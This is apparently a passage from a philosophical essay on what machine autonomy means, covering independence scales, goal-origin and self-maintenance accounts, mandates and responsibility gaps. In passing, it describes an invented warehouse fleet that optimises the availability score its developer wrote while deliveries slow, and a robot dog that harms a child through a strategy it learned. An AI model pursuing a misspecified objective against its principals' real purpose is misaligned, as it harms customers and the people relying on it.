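| Flips its bit whenever the environment's bit is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The copier scores zero because its environment determines what it does. The coin-tosser is free of its environment, but its own state does not determine its next state either, so it also scores zero. The machine that keeps its bit gets the highest score a one-bit machine can have, but if it makes a mistake one time in four, its score drops by about four-fifths.

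This is good evidence for part of the engineers' case. Independence comes in degrees, and we can calculate it without mentioning a self, a goal or a purpose. But a memory cell scores highest, and it only stays as it is, which isn't what people buy robots to do.

The last machine in the table works like a lamp with a button that switches it on or off with each press. A person who can see the lamp has complete control over it, yet it scores as high as the memory cell. If we ignore the environment and measure only how well we can predict the lamp's next state from its present one, the score drops to 0, because somebody presses the button half the time. We can't tell from either score who is in control. *The Information Theory of Individuality* describes such cases as complementary or synergistic, since we need to know both the system and the environment to predict what happens.

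A high score may even be undesirable. A warehouse fleet that moved its robots according to where they already stood, whatever orders came in, would tend to score higher than one that responded to every order, because customers' orders are part of the fleet's environment and ignoring them is a form of independence. Engineers want independence *in a task*, so they need to say what the task is, and that depends on somebody's purpose. They can still leave open whose purpose it is.

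### The objection to single scales

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, regard levels of autonomy as one of the myths. They distinguish self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. The early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them do, because a failure would have been so costly that a sizeable team of engineers managed them closely. The rovers were fairly self-sufficient but not very self-directed, and a single number for their autonomy would hide the difference. The opposite combination, a machine that is free to act beyond its competence, is more dangerous.

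Bradshaw and colleagues add that levels do not always form an order, because it can be unclear which of two actions is more autonomous. Levels also imply that a machine does one thing at a time, when it may be doing several at once. They draw on a US Defense Science Board task force, which had urged the Department of Defense to drop its debate over levels. The task force pointed out that a mission consists of many changing functions, and that human and computer can share the work differently in each.

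Competence also depends on the situation. An ordinary thermostat works very well by itself in a house, but its designers did not build it to serve as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. No machine or person is competent in every task and situation, so "fully autonomous" makes sense only for a given task and setting.

A defender of scales can accept nearly all of this and give each machine a profile instead of a number. Parasuraman and colleagues separated the functions in 2000, and ALFUS had added the mission and the environment by 2007. ALFUS also allows the level to vary during a mission. A profile could list what the Mars rovers were able to do alone separately from what NASA permitted, much as Feng and colleagues later separated capability from autonomy. If two profiles cannot be ranked, it is because neither machine is more autonomous overall, and a scale that ranked them anyway would be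 wrong.

Profiles describe teamwork less well. Bradshaw and colleagues criticize "strong silent automation", machines that work well alone but cannot tell anyone what they are doing, why, or when they will finish. ALFUS gives a vehicle credit for contacting the right person with the right information, so a profile can include some of this communication. But automating one part of a job also changes the parts that people still do, as Parasuraman and colleagues also stress, and a list of the machine's abilities will not describe the new job. Bradshaw and colleagues go further and deny that autonomy is a discrete property of a machine, and if they are right, a better profile would not help.

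The argument succeeds as an objection to single scales but mostly fails as an objection to measuring independence, because its remedy is to measure more things and state the conditions. This is less convenient for a buyer or regulator who wants one number, since she will have to choose weights for the different functions, and those weights will reflect what she cares about.

### A profile of the fleet

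Suppose the staff of the invented warehouse only enter delivery orders and read a log. The fleet avoids obstacles, chooses routes and parks without help, in a building whose layout it knows. It also revises its own routing rules, which Sifakis would class as self-adaptation. If the only other thing the staff can do is switch everything off, they are observers, and the fleet is at level 5 on the scale for AI agents. If a supervisor had to approve each new rule, the fleet would be closer to level 4. The fleet cannot choose the score that guides its revisions, but on this view that does not reduce its autonomy in other tasks.

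The idle robots show why the task matters. The fleet is independent at keeping robots charged and ready. NIST defines autonomy as an ability to achieve assigned goals, so the fleet is also autonomous at shortening delivery times only if it shortens them. If deliveries have slowed, the fleet is doing a different task very well without supervision. A profile can record both results, but the manager cannot learn from it which task is the fleet's real one. She would have to ask whoever assigned it, and the developer had delivery times in mind but wrote down availability.

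On this view, anyone who describes a system as autonomous should name the task, the conditions and the function every time. Those who regard machine autonomy as a metaphor would also want to know whose goals the machine pursues, but here a speaker may leave that out, because the claim would be equally true whoever had set them. "The fleet is 90 per cent autonomous" names none of these, so a manager cannot check it. She could check "On night shifts, with the aisles clear, the fleet chooses its own routes for parcel deliveries" by observing a night shift.

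## The view that autonomy requires goals of one's own

A profile of the warehouse fleet can list everything the fleet does alone and still omit where its goals came from. Some computer scientists and philosophers think the origin of a system's goals matters most. In their view, a system that chooses only the means to its goals is not autonomous, however well it manages by itself, because the goals must come from the system too. This requires less than Kantian self-legislation, since a system could have a goal of its own without recognising or rejecting any norm. A machine could therefore be autonomous in principle, and some who hold this view think a bacterium already is.

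Proponents of this view disagree about what makes a goal a system's own. Some say the system must have generated the goal. Others say that failing to achieve the goal must threaten the system's existence.

### Autonomy over means and over goals

In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Castelfranchi (1995) treats autonomy as a relation, because a system is always autonomous from something. It may be autonomous from its environment, if stimuli do not simply dictate its behaviour, or from other agents. He divides autonomy from other agents into executive autonomy, which concerns how to reach a goal, and motivational autonomy, which concerns the goals themselves. In slides for a conference talk, Castelfranchi (2011) adds that the relation varies with the goal and the context. For example, a courier might depend on her dispatcher for the addresses but not for the route. He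 regards having one's own goals as full autonomy and executive autonomy alone as a lesser form.

In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) turn a similar idea into a definition. They start with objects, which have attributes and can take part in actions. An object with at least one goal is an agent, and an agent with at least one motivation is an autonomous agent.

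For Luck and d'Inverno, the goal that makes something an agent can be someone else's. A coffee cup is an agent while it stores a person's coffee, and just an object again when nobody is using it. The cup satisfies the person's goal but has none of its own. Under this broad definition, most artefacts are agents whenever somebody uses them, so calling a piece of software an agent gives almost no information about its autonomy.

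The cup gets its goal from the customer. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end, so some agents must generate their own. Luck and d'Inverno say these agents generate goals from motivations. A goal describes a state of the world to bring about, whereas a motivation is a desire or preference that can give rise to goals. Greed, for example, does not describe a state of the world, but it might lead someone to adopt the goal of robbing a bank.

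They imagine a robot on a car production line with motivations of achievement, hunger and self-preservation. Achievement means fixing tyres onto cars, so the robot normally generates goals to do that. When its power runs low, hunger leads it to generate the goal of recharging. If it works for so long that it might overheat, self-preservation leads it to pause. Nobody tells it when to switch between these goals, and by their definition it is autonomous.

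This requirement is easy to satisfy. An engineer could write a rule that sends a robot to its charger when the battery falls below 20 per cent, and call the rule hunger. Sifakis's systems choose from a list of goals that engineers put in beforehand, and the tyre robot may do no more than that. Whether a program selects a goal or generates one may depend on how we describe the program.

In a later paper, *Autonomy: A Nice Idea in Theory*, Luck and d'Inverno distinguish this strong sense of autonomy from independence. Independence comes in degrees and is often a useful approximation of autonomy, but an agent can depend on someone for a particular goal and still be autonomous. It can also adopt another agent's goal to further its own ends, as a plumber does when she fixes a stranger's boiler for money. An autonomous agent can therefore follow an order if it has its own reason to do so.

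### Agents that choose what to practise

The tyre robot has only a few things to do. Researchers have also built learning agents that acquire skills by setting themselves many different goals. In a simple case, the agent might be a robot arm that has to learn to push a block around a table.

The developer first gives the arm a space of possible goals, here every position on the table, and a test for whether the block has reached a given position. The arm picks a position and tries to push the block there. The test scores the attempt, and a learning procedure adjusts the arm's behaviour. The arm can also learn from a miss. If it aimed for the left corner and the block stopped in the middle, it can store the attempt as a successful way of reaching the middle.

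It then has to decide what to try next. One method is to record the success rate for each region of the table and favour the regions where

learning progress = |recent success rate − earlier success rate|

is largest. Suppose the arm's success rate has gone from 98 to 99 per cent for nearby positions, from 30 to 50 per cent for the middle of the table, and has stayed at 0 for a far corner that it cannot reach. It will mostly practise the middle, where its progress is 20 percentage points. Once its success rate there levels off, it will move on to whatever it is then learning fastest.

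Nobody told the arm to spend the afternoon on the middle of the table, and its developer might not have predicted that it would. In that sense the arm set its own goal, but the developer supplied the space of goals, the test for success and the preference for progress. A more flexible arm might learn the space of goals from experience, but it would still need some criterion for which goals were worth trying.

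### The developer's purpose one level up

A built-in motivation looks like the developer's purpose in a more general form. A developer who wants a versatile arm gives it a preference for learning, much as she might have given it a list of exercises. Luck and d'Inverno come close to conceding this when they say that nobody can control a strongly autonomous agent from outside, by definition, but that designers can choose motivations that constrain and guide it. They call this control "on-board".

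However, the developer's purpose and the system's motivation can differ. The car maker wants tyres fitted to its cars and has no interest in the robot's battery for its own sake. A motivation can also outlast the purpose it served. The arm may keep practising after it has learned all the skills its developer wanted. Only experiments can show what such systems come to pursue over time.

Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, asks for more than a built-in motivation. A weakly autonomous system chooses actions under goals that others have defined. A strongly autonomous system also has a "self-modification function", which can rebuild its standards for evaluating actions and so change its goals. This leads to the same regress as in Gransche's navigation system, unless nothing guides the rebuilding, in which case the new goals are arbitrary.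 Yamada also supports the idea that an agent could develop intelligence by maximising value, without externally set goals, if its value function is appropriately designed, but somebody has to design that function.

The best reply to this regress is that people did not choose their hunger or curiosity, so the origin of a motivation can't be the whole test of whether it is one's own. But this does not show that the tyre robot's hunger belongs to the robot. A person who never eats will die, whereas the robot's hunger is a number that someone labelled "hunger".

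### Why a goal module is not enough

Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (not) to model autonomous behaviour*, built simulated agents to show what goes wrong when engineers treat goal-setting as one more function to add. Each agent moves left and right while circles and diamonds fall towards it. Artificial evolution, which varies a population of control networks and keeps the better ones, produced agents that catch circles and avoid diamonds when an external signal is 0, and do the reverse when it is 1. The best agents succeeded over 85 per cent of the time.

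They then replaced the external signal with a circuit of two artificial neurons inside the agent. The circuit oscillates while nothing is in view. When an object appears, the circuit settles at a high or a low value, depending partly on where it was in its cycle, and the rest of the network uses this value to select which shape to catch. The agent now sometimes approaches a circle and sometimes avoids one. An observer might call it capricious, and in a loose sense it sets its own goals.

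Di Paolo and Iizuka reject this description. The circuit could just as well send its signal by remote control from another room, so adding it only replaces a human controller with a module. They conclude that autonomy is a property of how a whole system is organised, not a function that one part performs.

The remote control is weaker evidence than they suggest, since one could also imagine moving part of an animal's brain to another room. A better reason for their conclusion is that the module and the agent depend so little on each other. The circuit receives input from the visual sensors, but catching the chosen shape does nothing to keep the circuit or the agent going, and the circuit could issue the opposite instruction every time without harm to itself.

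Their alternative is an agent that can approach either of two kinds of light. Its designers associate each behaviour with a range of activity in the agent's neural network. While the activity stays within a range, the network's connections stay the same. If something pushes the activity out of range, the connections change until the activity returns to one of the ranges, possibly the one for the other light. The agent can therefore stick with one light for a while and later switch, and no single component contains its preference. The designers still chose the lights and the ranges, and Di Paolo and Iizuka do not claim that the agent is fully autonomous.

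They also point out that most work in robotics concerns agents that are busy with a task. People often finish a task or give up on it without having another goal ready. Someone who puts down a page might hear a car horn, look out of the window and notice that the garden needs work. Robots that evolved to find a target tend instead to hover around it once they have found it. An agent that generated goals as people do would need to resist distraction while working but become easy to distract once it stopped.

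### Systems that produce themselves

In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that a living thing is a system that produces itself, and they called this autopoiesis. In an autopoietic system, a network of processes makes the components that keep the network running and separate it from its surroundings. For example, the chemicals in a cell make the membrane that holds them in. A car plant is not autopoietic, because it makes cars and relies on people to maintain it.

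Varela later wanted a concept of autonomy that was not limited to living things. In *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979), he called a system autonomous if its processes depend on one another and together make it a recognisable unit, even if they do not physically build its parts. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, explains that outside events can trigger changes in such a system but cannot control what those changes are.

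In *Autonomy: a review and a reappraisal*, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) use this work to separate two things that artificial life researchers had been calling autonomy. A system has behavioural autonomy if it acts in its environment without outside direction, whether or not a designer decided what counts as the system. It has constitutive autonomy if it produces and maintains itself as a distinct system.

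They find a drawback in each concept. The behavioural concept applies to both robots and animals, but many systems meet its requirements trivially. One author they discuss was willing to attribute to a thermostat an overriding concern about what to do next. The constitutive concept is more precise, but it excludes all current robots and most if not all other artificial agents, because a robot's continued existence has little to do with what it does. A car, for example, stays intact while parked, whereas a cell falls apart if it stops working.

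Froese and colleagues therefore treat the two kinds of autonomy as separate dimensions. Behavioural autonomy comes in degrees. Whether constitutive autonomy does is less clear, because Varela thought a system was either autopoietic or not, while others have proposed degrees based on how much a system contributes to its own persistence. In 2007, Froese and colleagues judged that artificial agents had become more autonomous in behaviour since the first European conference on artificial life in the early 1990s. Much less research had addressed how a system's identity could arise from its own operation. The engineers' scales for robots and AI agents measure only behaviour, so a machine could reach the top of every scale and have no constitutive autonomy.

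### A robot with nothing at stake

A system that produces itself does not necessarily have a goal. In *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy* (2007, first published in 2005), Haselager connects the two. He thinks that roboticists and philosophers talk past each other about autonomy, so he asks instead what makes a goal genuinely one's own. His answer is the body and its continuing effort to stay stable.

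A 2007 summary on the blog *Institutional Robotics* quotes his condition that goals must arise from the body and control system working together to "maintain homeostasis", or keep internal conditions within the range the system needs. The system does not have to be free to drop the goal. A thirsty animal did not choose to need water and cannot stop needing it, but drinking is still the animal's goal because it will die otherwise.

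The chess-playing robot fails this condition. It works towards winning, but if it loses, its body and program carry on as before. Losing matters to the people who built the robot or bet on it. Nothing is at stake for the robot, so there is no reason to attribute the goal of winning to it rather than to them, and a better chess program would not change this.

A robot that regulates its own energy has a stronger claim to goals of its own. According to the blog's summary, Haselager allows that it is in some way aiming at such a goal, since it will stop running if it fails. But not much is at stake for the robot, because a flat battery leaves it intact and someone can recharge it, whereas an animal that runs out of energy cannot be restarted. Di Paolo and Iizuka include this difference in their definition of an autonomous system, whose identity must be "precarious", meaning that its component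 processes would tend to run down without the organisation of the whole.

In 2009, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set out three conditions that a system must meet to be an agent. It must distinguish itself from its environment, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by its own norms. Tomczyk calls these conditions individuality, asymmetry and normativity.

Each condition excludes different cases. Most robots have trouble with individuality because their designers decide where they begin and end, and we could count the charger as part of the robot or not. A Parkinson's tremor shows why norms are necessary. The person is an individual and the tremor comes from within her, but it is not her action, because it isn't aimed at anything she values. A candle flame keeps its form for a while by drawing in wax and air, but it does nothing to improve its situation. A bacterium,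 by contrast, swims towards sugar, and its swimming can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from its needs.

Deriving all goals from self-maintenance is harder. A person who dies for a cause seems to have that cause as her own goal, although pursuing it destroys the body whose self-maintenance was supposed to make her goals her own. Di Paolo and Iizuka's account could include this case because it allows self-sustaining processes above the level of metabolism, including patterns of behaviour and social interaction. The martyr's goal might then maintain a way of life. But if a habit can sustain itself, the body matters less than Haselager suggested, and we should at least consider whether a software process could do the same.

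### Whose goals explain the machine

Popa argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that any goals an artificial system set for itself would still be sub-goals of something people wanted. Popa accepts that AI systems can have behavioural autonomy, and even minimal agency in the sense of Barandiaran and colleagues. But in Popa's view, the norms such a system follows come from the people who design and approve it.

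Popa's example is software that monitors a user's mental health. It might learn to recognise warning signs that nobody listed in advance, and decide to suggest a helpline. It would still be pursuing a goal its designers set, which is to get people to seek help when they need it. Popa extends the argument to artificial organisms that can reproduce. Scientists might build them because letting them reproduce uses fewer resources than making every generation from scratch, and then even the offspring would exist because of the research project.

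The argument is convincing for the monitoring software, which has no needs that could compete with its designers' goals, but it is weaker for the organisms. A farmer may breed a sheepdog to herd sheep, and his plans explain why the dog exists and much of what it does, but the dog's hunger is still its own. Similarly, a human goal can explain why an artificial organism exists without being the goal the organism pursues. Popa contrasts machines with animals, whose goals are survival and reproduction, but the sheepdog has these goals as well as a breeder's purpose. Daniel Dennett would challenge the contrast differently, since he thinks even our own purposes derive from natural selection.

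Popa's main concern is responsibility. If the software classifies a user as recovered too early and she becomes ill again, it has failed at the task its designers gave it. We should then examine its programming and training, and the institutions that approved it. This advice is sensible, but it would still apply if machines could have goals of their own, just as we hold owners responsible for their dogs' bites even though dogs have goals of their own.

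### Whether self-maintenance excludes useful machines

An engineer might object that no product could pass the test of self-maintenance. Di Paolo and Iizuka themselves say that if a designer fully specifies a system's identity, the system can only follow the laws in its design, however adaptive it is. Building an autonomous machine would then seem impossible by definition, because the engineer would have to design something that no outsider can design.

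Froese and colleagues reply that the designer's job would change to providing the right materials and conditions for a system to form itself, somewhat as a brewer provides sugar and warmth and leaves the yeast to grow. The designer would have no less work to do, and they think more sophisticated models of autonomy may need more intelligent intervention from designers. Varela also thought people could build autopoietic systems in principle, and Froese and colleagues report that chemists have been working on laboratory models of cellular life since the early 1990s.

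The requirement might also be too strict. *Bio-agency and the possibility of artificial agents* (Meincke 2018) discusses philosophers who argue that robots are not agents because agency requires metabolism. Meincke agrees that they have found important differences between organisms and existing robots, but objects that they infer what agency could be from the agency we happen to know. Tomczyk similarly expects that an artificial autonomous system, if anyone ever creates one, would function just like an organism without being biologically alive.

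Something that maintains itself can still be useful. Yeast and sheepdogs maintain themselves, and people use them by arranging things so that what is good for the organism is also good for its keeper. A machine with needs could be useful in the same way. It would probably be less reliable, as a dog is when it smells food, and most manufacturers would prefer a machine without needs. Luck and d'Inverno add that many problems do not need strongly autonomous agents, and that independence from a user or designer can often be bad.

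The self-maintenance account excludes nearly every machine on sale because of how people build machines and what they want from them. A buyer comparing two robots should use the engineers' profiles instead, because this account won't help with that comparison.

### Moral status

Switching off a machine probably doesn't wrong it if nothing can go well or badly for it, but it might if the machine has goals of its own. Formosa and colleagues examine this question by relating agency and autonomy to moral patiency, the status of something to which we can owe moral duties.

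They begin with basic agency, which they illustrate with a bacterium that keeps adjusting to its surroundings in order to survive. It has a goal but need not be conscious. Full autonomy also requires setting one's own goals, having a genuine choice and reflecting critically on one's values. They illustrate the lack of genuine choice with the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit who can only choose whether to drink a drop of water now or later. He has options, but too few to direct his own life. They also require that an agent's values be its own, and they compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, with values that others imposed and that they cannot revise.

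Moral agents can be responsible for what they do. A bear that steals food from campers is not a moral agent, but it is a moral patient, since torturing it would wrong it. Even philosophers who disagree about the bear generally assume that every moral agent is also a moral patient. Formosa and colleagues suggest that a machine could be an exception. A future system without consciousness might be a moral agent in a limited sense if it could identify the moral considerations in a wide range of new cases, weigh conflicting principles and act on the result. But they think that being a moral patient requires consciously registering that one's interests have been promoted or frustrated, so we would owe this machine nothing.

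If they are right, having goals of one's own is not enough for moral status. A machine could meet all three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, as a bacterium does, and still be something that nobody can wrong. Someone who bases moral status on full autonomy might still grant it to a machine that could reflect on and revise its values. On either view, evidence that a machine maintains itself would not settle how we should treat it.

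Their claims about current systems are mostly conditional. They show that if agency requires a system to pursue its own aims through continuous engagement with its surroundings, a system that only optimises what its developer specified does not have it. They assume, mainly on the basis of other people's work, that current systems fit this description. For instance, they describe language models as static, reactive and unable to learn from experience in real time. This description fits a model whose parameters stay fixed after training, but not a system that keeps learning after release. For such a system, they must rely on the claim that its learning stays within an objective somebody else set. But a bacterium cannot revise its aim of surviving either, so they need something like Haselager's account of what makes an aim one's own to explain why a fixed aim disqualifies the machine and not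 the bacterium.

They also assume, without argument, that artificial systems lack consciousness. In footnotes they say that the link between consciousness and moral patiency needs much more defence than they give it, and that they are only exploring what follows if moral agency does not require consciousness. They therefore give a reason to think that something could be a moral agent without being a moral patient, but they do not show that any existing machine is either.

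### What the fleet stands to lose

The warehouse fleet is probably autonomous by Luck and d'Inverno's definition. The availability score works like a motivation, since it does not describe any particular arrangement of robots, and the fleet generates goals from it, such as keeping four robots beside the east charger. The developer chose the score, but that does not set it apart from the tyre robot's hunger, which she would also have chosen.

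On the self-maintenance account, the fleet has no goals of its own. It keeps its batteries charged because the score rewards availability, though this may look like an animal's habit of eating. If the developer changed the score to reward empty batteries, the fleet would learn to drain them just as efficiently. This would not go against the fleet's interests, because it has none, and a technician could recharge it afterwards.

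This account is more plausible because it explains why the fleet's "hunger" differs from an animal's, whereas the definition by motivations depends heavily on what we call a motivation. The conclusion could be different for another machine. Suppose a fleet had to obtain its own power and repair itself, or else fall apart permanently. If it parked beside the chargers to keep itself going, it would have its own reasons for being there.

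On this view, we should call a system autonomous only if we can name a goal of its own and say what it would lose by failing. If the system only derives its goals from a score, we should mention the score and who chose it. The manager could say that the fleet sets its own parking targets to improve an availability score chosen by the developer. If she says that the fleet wants to stay charged, she should be able to explain what the fleet, rather than her customers, would lose if a battery went flat.

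## The view that autonomy is a relation between machines, people and organisations

Some sociologists, philosophers and designers of AI agents think a machine's autonomy depends on how people and machines share an action and who keeps authority over it. On this view, autonomy can change while the machine stays the same. In the warehouse example, whether the operator may stop the fleet tonight depends on a contract, and whether anyone would notice that something was wrong depends on the staff. An inspector could not learn either fact by taking the fleet apart, reading its score and testing its batteries.

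The Greek idea was already relational in this sense, if Bickerman and Ostwald are right about *autonomia*.

### Which parts of an action pass to the machine

The sociologist Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer develops this idea for tools in a chapter of *Autonome Systeme und Arbeit*, edited by Hirsch-Kreinsen and Karačić (2019). He starts with the least autonomous technology he can find and works up. He divides a purposeful action into three dimensions: effective (producing the change in the world), regulative (guiding how the action unfolds) and intentional (having the goal from which the steps follow). Someone who pours filter coffee by hand performs all three herself.

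A coffee machine boils the water and pours it in portions. It has taken over part of the effective dimension and, because it keeps the filter from overflowing, part of the regulative one. The goal is still the drinker's. Schulz-Schaeffer also distinguishes steering an action, which means making it follow a plan, from controlling it, which means being able to see when it departs from the plan and step in. The drinker has given up steering but kept control, because she knows how to make coffee and will notice if the machine gets it wrong.

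A banknote counter, by contrast, counts a thousand notes a minute, which no person can do. A cashier can test it beforehand, but she cannot check it while it counts, because she would have to count as fast as it does. She has therefore lost control as well as steering. She can still trust the counter, because a machine of this kind, when in working order, can only do what it was built to do.

That reason for trust does not apply to a navigation device. The device weighs distances, closures and traffic, and may recommend a road the driver would never have chosen. It takes over the planning, although she still steers. An automatic parking system takes over both planning and steering. Schulz-Schaeffer compares using a navigation device to hiring a lawyer, who knows better than his client which defence serves the client's interests. The lawyer plans how to reach the client's goal. On this analysis,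 a technology becomes more autonomous as its planning separates from its user's intention.

However, a system that chooses the means to a person's goal also influences the goal a little. A route planner, for example, may choose a faster train connection with a tighter change, and a traveller who cared most about being punctual may notice this only after setting off. Schulz-Schaeffer leaves open how far this influence goes when a technology makes a new action possible. In his example, a hiker with an empty bottle comes to a spring and decides to fill it for later. Quenching a future thirst is the hiker's own goal, but without the bottle the hiker might never have pursued it.

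The analysis supports the relational view because control depends on what the user knows. The same navigation device might leave a local taxi driver in control but not a tourist. Schulz-Schaeffer argues that we cannot judge a machine's autonomy as an instrument from its functions alone, though he does not deny that they matter. But he assumes that somebody is using the machine for a purpose, so his analysis hardly applies to a machine that nobody is using.

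### Who holds the mandate

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, offers a definition that covers both cases. The paper is theoretical, reports no experiments, and is mainly about personal assistants that run all day. Its central term is the mandate, a record of what a system may do on behalf of a person or organisation, the principal. The principal creates the mandate by an act of authorisation, the system's behaviour on the principal's behalf originates from it, and the principal can revoke it. If J<sub>t</sub> is the mandate at time t, an agent is autonomous when

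J<sub>t</sub> = ∅

that is, when no mandate over it is in force. Otherwise it is delegated.

The system must first count as an agent, which for Ferreira requires lasting intentions, perception of the situation, some way of judging what matters in it, selection among permitted behaviours, and feedback that revises all of these. A thermostat does not meet these requirements, but its setpoint is a minimal mandate, because a person gives the device a task by setting it and can change or clear it at will. This produces four classes.

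| | Someone holds a mandate | Nobody holds a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the minimum for an agent | Delegated agent, such as a coding agent working for a developer | Autonomous agent, such as a program that learns a game by playing against itself |
| Falls short of it | Delegated system, such as a thermostat with a setpoint | Unmandated system |

A so-called autonomous car is delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, however well it drives. A system whose maker wrote all its goals would still be autonomous once nobody retained authority over how it pursued them. An agent that another agent built and then released from all authority would be autonomous from its first action. Ferreira considers the origin of the goals irrelevant, unlike those who require an autonomous system to have goals of its own.

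A machine's owner and its principal can be different parties, so ownership does not settle whom the machine acts for either. The owner keeps the machine running and can shut it down, while the principal determines what it may do on her behalf. When a vendor runs an agent for a customer, for example, the vendor can be the owner and the customer the principal.

Ferreira's distinction between an owner and a principal is less clear than the argument requires. An owner who can stop a program, rewrite its goal and restart it effectively has authority over its goals. Ferreira says that an owner who records goals for an agent and keeps the authority to override them is a principal. By that rule, the game-playing program in the table seems to be delegated, because the researchers who defined winning can usually change that definition. Autonomous agents might then be very rare, though this is not obviously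 a fault in Ferreira's definition.

### An abandoned machine

In another invented case, a farmer sends a solar-powered weeding robot into a remote field. It recognises weeds, judges which are most urgent and learns from its mistakes, so we will assume that it is an agent. The farmer dies, and the robot goes on weeding without her heirs knowing that it exists. If her mandate ended with her death, the robot changed from a delegated agent to an autonomous one when she died, although nothing in its program changed.

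Something can gain a relational property without changing itself, as a woman becomes an aunt when her sister gives birth in another country. The definition is also useful in the robot's case. The owner of an agent without a principal is responsible for it, so the heirs are responsible for the robot. If they find it and set it to work elsewhere, it is delegated again. If the farmer had left behind a sprinkler on a timer, it would be only an unmandated system.

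The robot is now free of anyone's authority, but it does not govern itself. It still follows the rules it had on Monday, for the benefit of someone who has died, so in Kant's terms it is as heteronomous as ever.

The case is harder if the farmer is alive but the radio link has failed and she cannot find the robot. She is entitled to recall it but unable to. Ferreira requires that the principal "can revoke" the mandate, which could refer to entitlement or ability. If entitlement is enough, the robot is still delegated, even though it is as far out of reach as the abandoned one. If ability is necessary, the robot becomes autonomous whenever a hill blocks the signal and delegated again when the signal returns. Entitlement seems the better reading, since Ferreira treats a mandate as a record of authority. But that reading leaves open who has control in Schulz-Schaeffer's sense, and it may be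 that nobody does.

### The people around the machine

A machine can also look as if nobody has authority over it because people have stopped noticing those who do. *Reframing AI Discourse* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2017) calls this "sociotechnical blindness". To counter it, the paper distinguishes a computational artefact (a program with any sensors and motors it uses) from an AI system, which also includes the people and institutions that make the artefact useful.

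On this view, an artefact can be autonomous in a modest sense if conditions in its surroundings determine its course of action while it runs, without human intervention. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers also runs without intervention, but it isn't autonomous in this sense because its programmer fixed every step in advance. The main example is a program that buys shares in the best company. If two companies tie, one version asks the user, while another takes the first in alphabetical order or tosses a coin. The second version is more autonomous, but only because a programmer decided how it should break ties.

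The AI system always includes people. Even in an office where nobody can touch the thermostat, a maintenance worker sets the temperature, or someone sets the parameters of the program that controls it. As Johnson and Verdicchio note, David Mindell had already made a similar point using the example of machines that explore the deep sea and space, where we might expect people to matter least. The remote staff behind robotaxis are a more recent example.

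Johnson and Verdicchio also argue that an artefact cannot go beyond its programming and hardware, even if it learns. A chess robot could not kill the person unplugging it unless somebody had given it the means. Microsoft's Twitter bot learned racial slurs from other users, but it did not learn to use internet banking. This limit is reassuring in a robot vacuum cleaner, but much less so in a software agent with a web browser and a command line, because there is very little the agent cannot do with those tools. Still, somebody decided to give the agent them, and Johnson and Verdicchio are right to direct attention to that person.

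Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, doubt that we can neatly separate the contributions of people and machines. They describe Noah, a boy whose precautionary handwashing during the pandemic became a compulsion. His case condenses observations from two research projects on sensors in psychotherapy. A wristband measures his skin conductance and heart rate and gently signals when his stress rises, so that he can use strategies he learned in therapy. His washing is largely automatic, whereas the wristband may revise its own thresholds as it collects data. Crediting the boy with all the autonomy and the device with none would therefore be too simple. Kropp and Renner speak of "co-agency", which emerges from the boy, the device and the therapists together.

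In this account, certain people authorise the use of AI in therapy, and the AI is never among them. Those people keep the authority to set up the network, even though action may be spread across all of it. This part of the account bears most directly on responsibility.

### Responsibility when nobody foresaw the harm

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can justly be held responsible for what a machine has done. Johnson and Verdicchio discuss his example of AIBO, a robot dog. The dog learns by experiment that it can save battery power by galloping, and while galloping around a flat it runs into a small child and injures him. Matthias considers this development unforeseeable.

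Johnson and Verdicchio deny that there is a gap. They argue that the designers gave the dog the goal of saving power and the ability to gallop, so they should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles. This is convincing about the dog, because its designers did not need to predict galloping to know that a moving robot might hit a child. It is less convincing as a general answer, because the missing safeguard is easy to name after an accident, and for some machines designers may not foresee even the kind of harm.

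Christoph Hubig's argument, in his chapter in the volume on autonomous systems and work, relies less on foresight. He thinks that people can delegate decisions to a machine by specifying its functions and designing its training, and can in a weak sense delegate responsibility for those decisions too. But they remain responsible for having delegated them. A machine cannot take over this responsibility because it cannot recognise principles, a point on which Gransche's argument also relied. It might report that it lacks information or has not finished learning, but it could not report that it declined a chance to learn something because it rejected the principle behind it.

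According to Hubig, who is responsible for what also depends on how a machine learns. In supervised learning, people label the examples. In unsupervised learning, the system forms its own categories. In reinforcement learning, it searches for a strategy that earns a high reward. If AIBO learned by reinforcement, the obvious person to question is whoever decided to reward it for saving power.

Hubig admits that responsibility is difficult to divide. Users train the machines they work with and adapt to them, so we cannot always attribute one part of an accident to a person and another to a machine. He wants developers to be open about training conditions, and the parties to settle their responsibilities within what he calls a responsibility network. He also considers an "e-person", a legal entity with a fund for damages to which everyone involved would contribute. Another legal option he considers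 is to extend the strict liability that already applies to the keepers of cars, who may have to pay for damage without being at fault.

The legal proposals show that Matthias's gap is narrower than it first appears. Matthias is right that it would be unfair to blame the designers if they took every reasonable precaution and nobody could have foreseen even the type of injury. But the child's family can receive compensation without anyone being to blame. Kropp and Renner also distinguish accountability for what has happened from responsibility for preventing future harm. Somebody can have a duty to stop the dog galloping indoors from now on, even if nobody was to blame the first time.

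Relational accounts are less helpful when they say that responsibility cannot belong to individual actors because it arises in the network. A parent with an injured child needs to know whom to approach, and "the network" doesn't identify anyone. Ferreira does, by making the principal answerable while a mandate is in force and the owner answerable when there is none. Under this rule, a true gap would open only if a machine had neither a principal nor an owner, which is why Ferreira wants every agent to have an identifiable owner with the power to shut it down.

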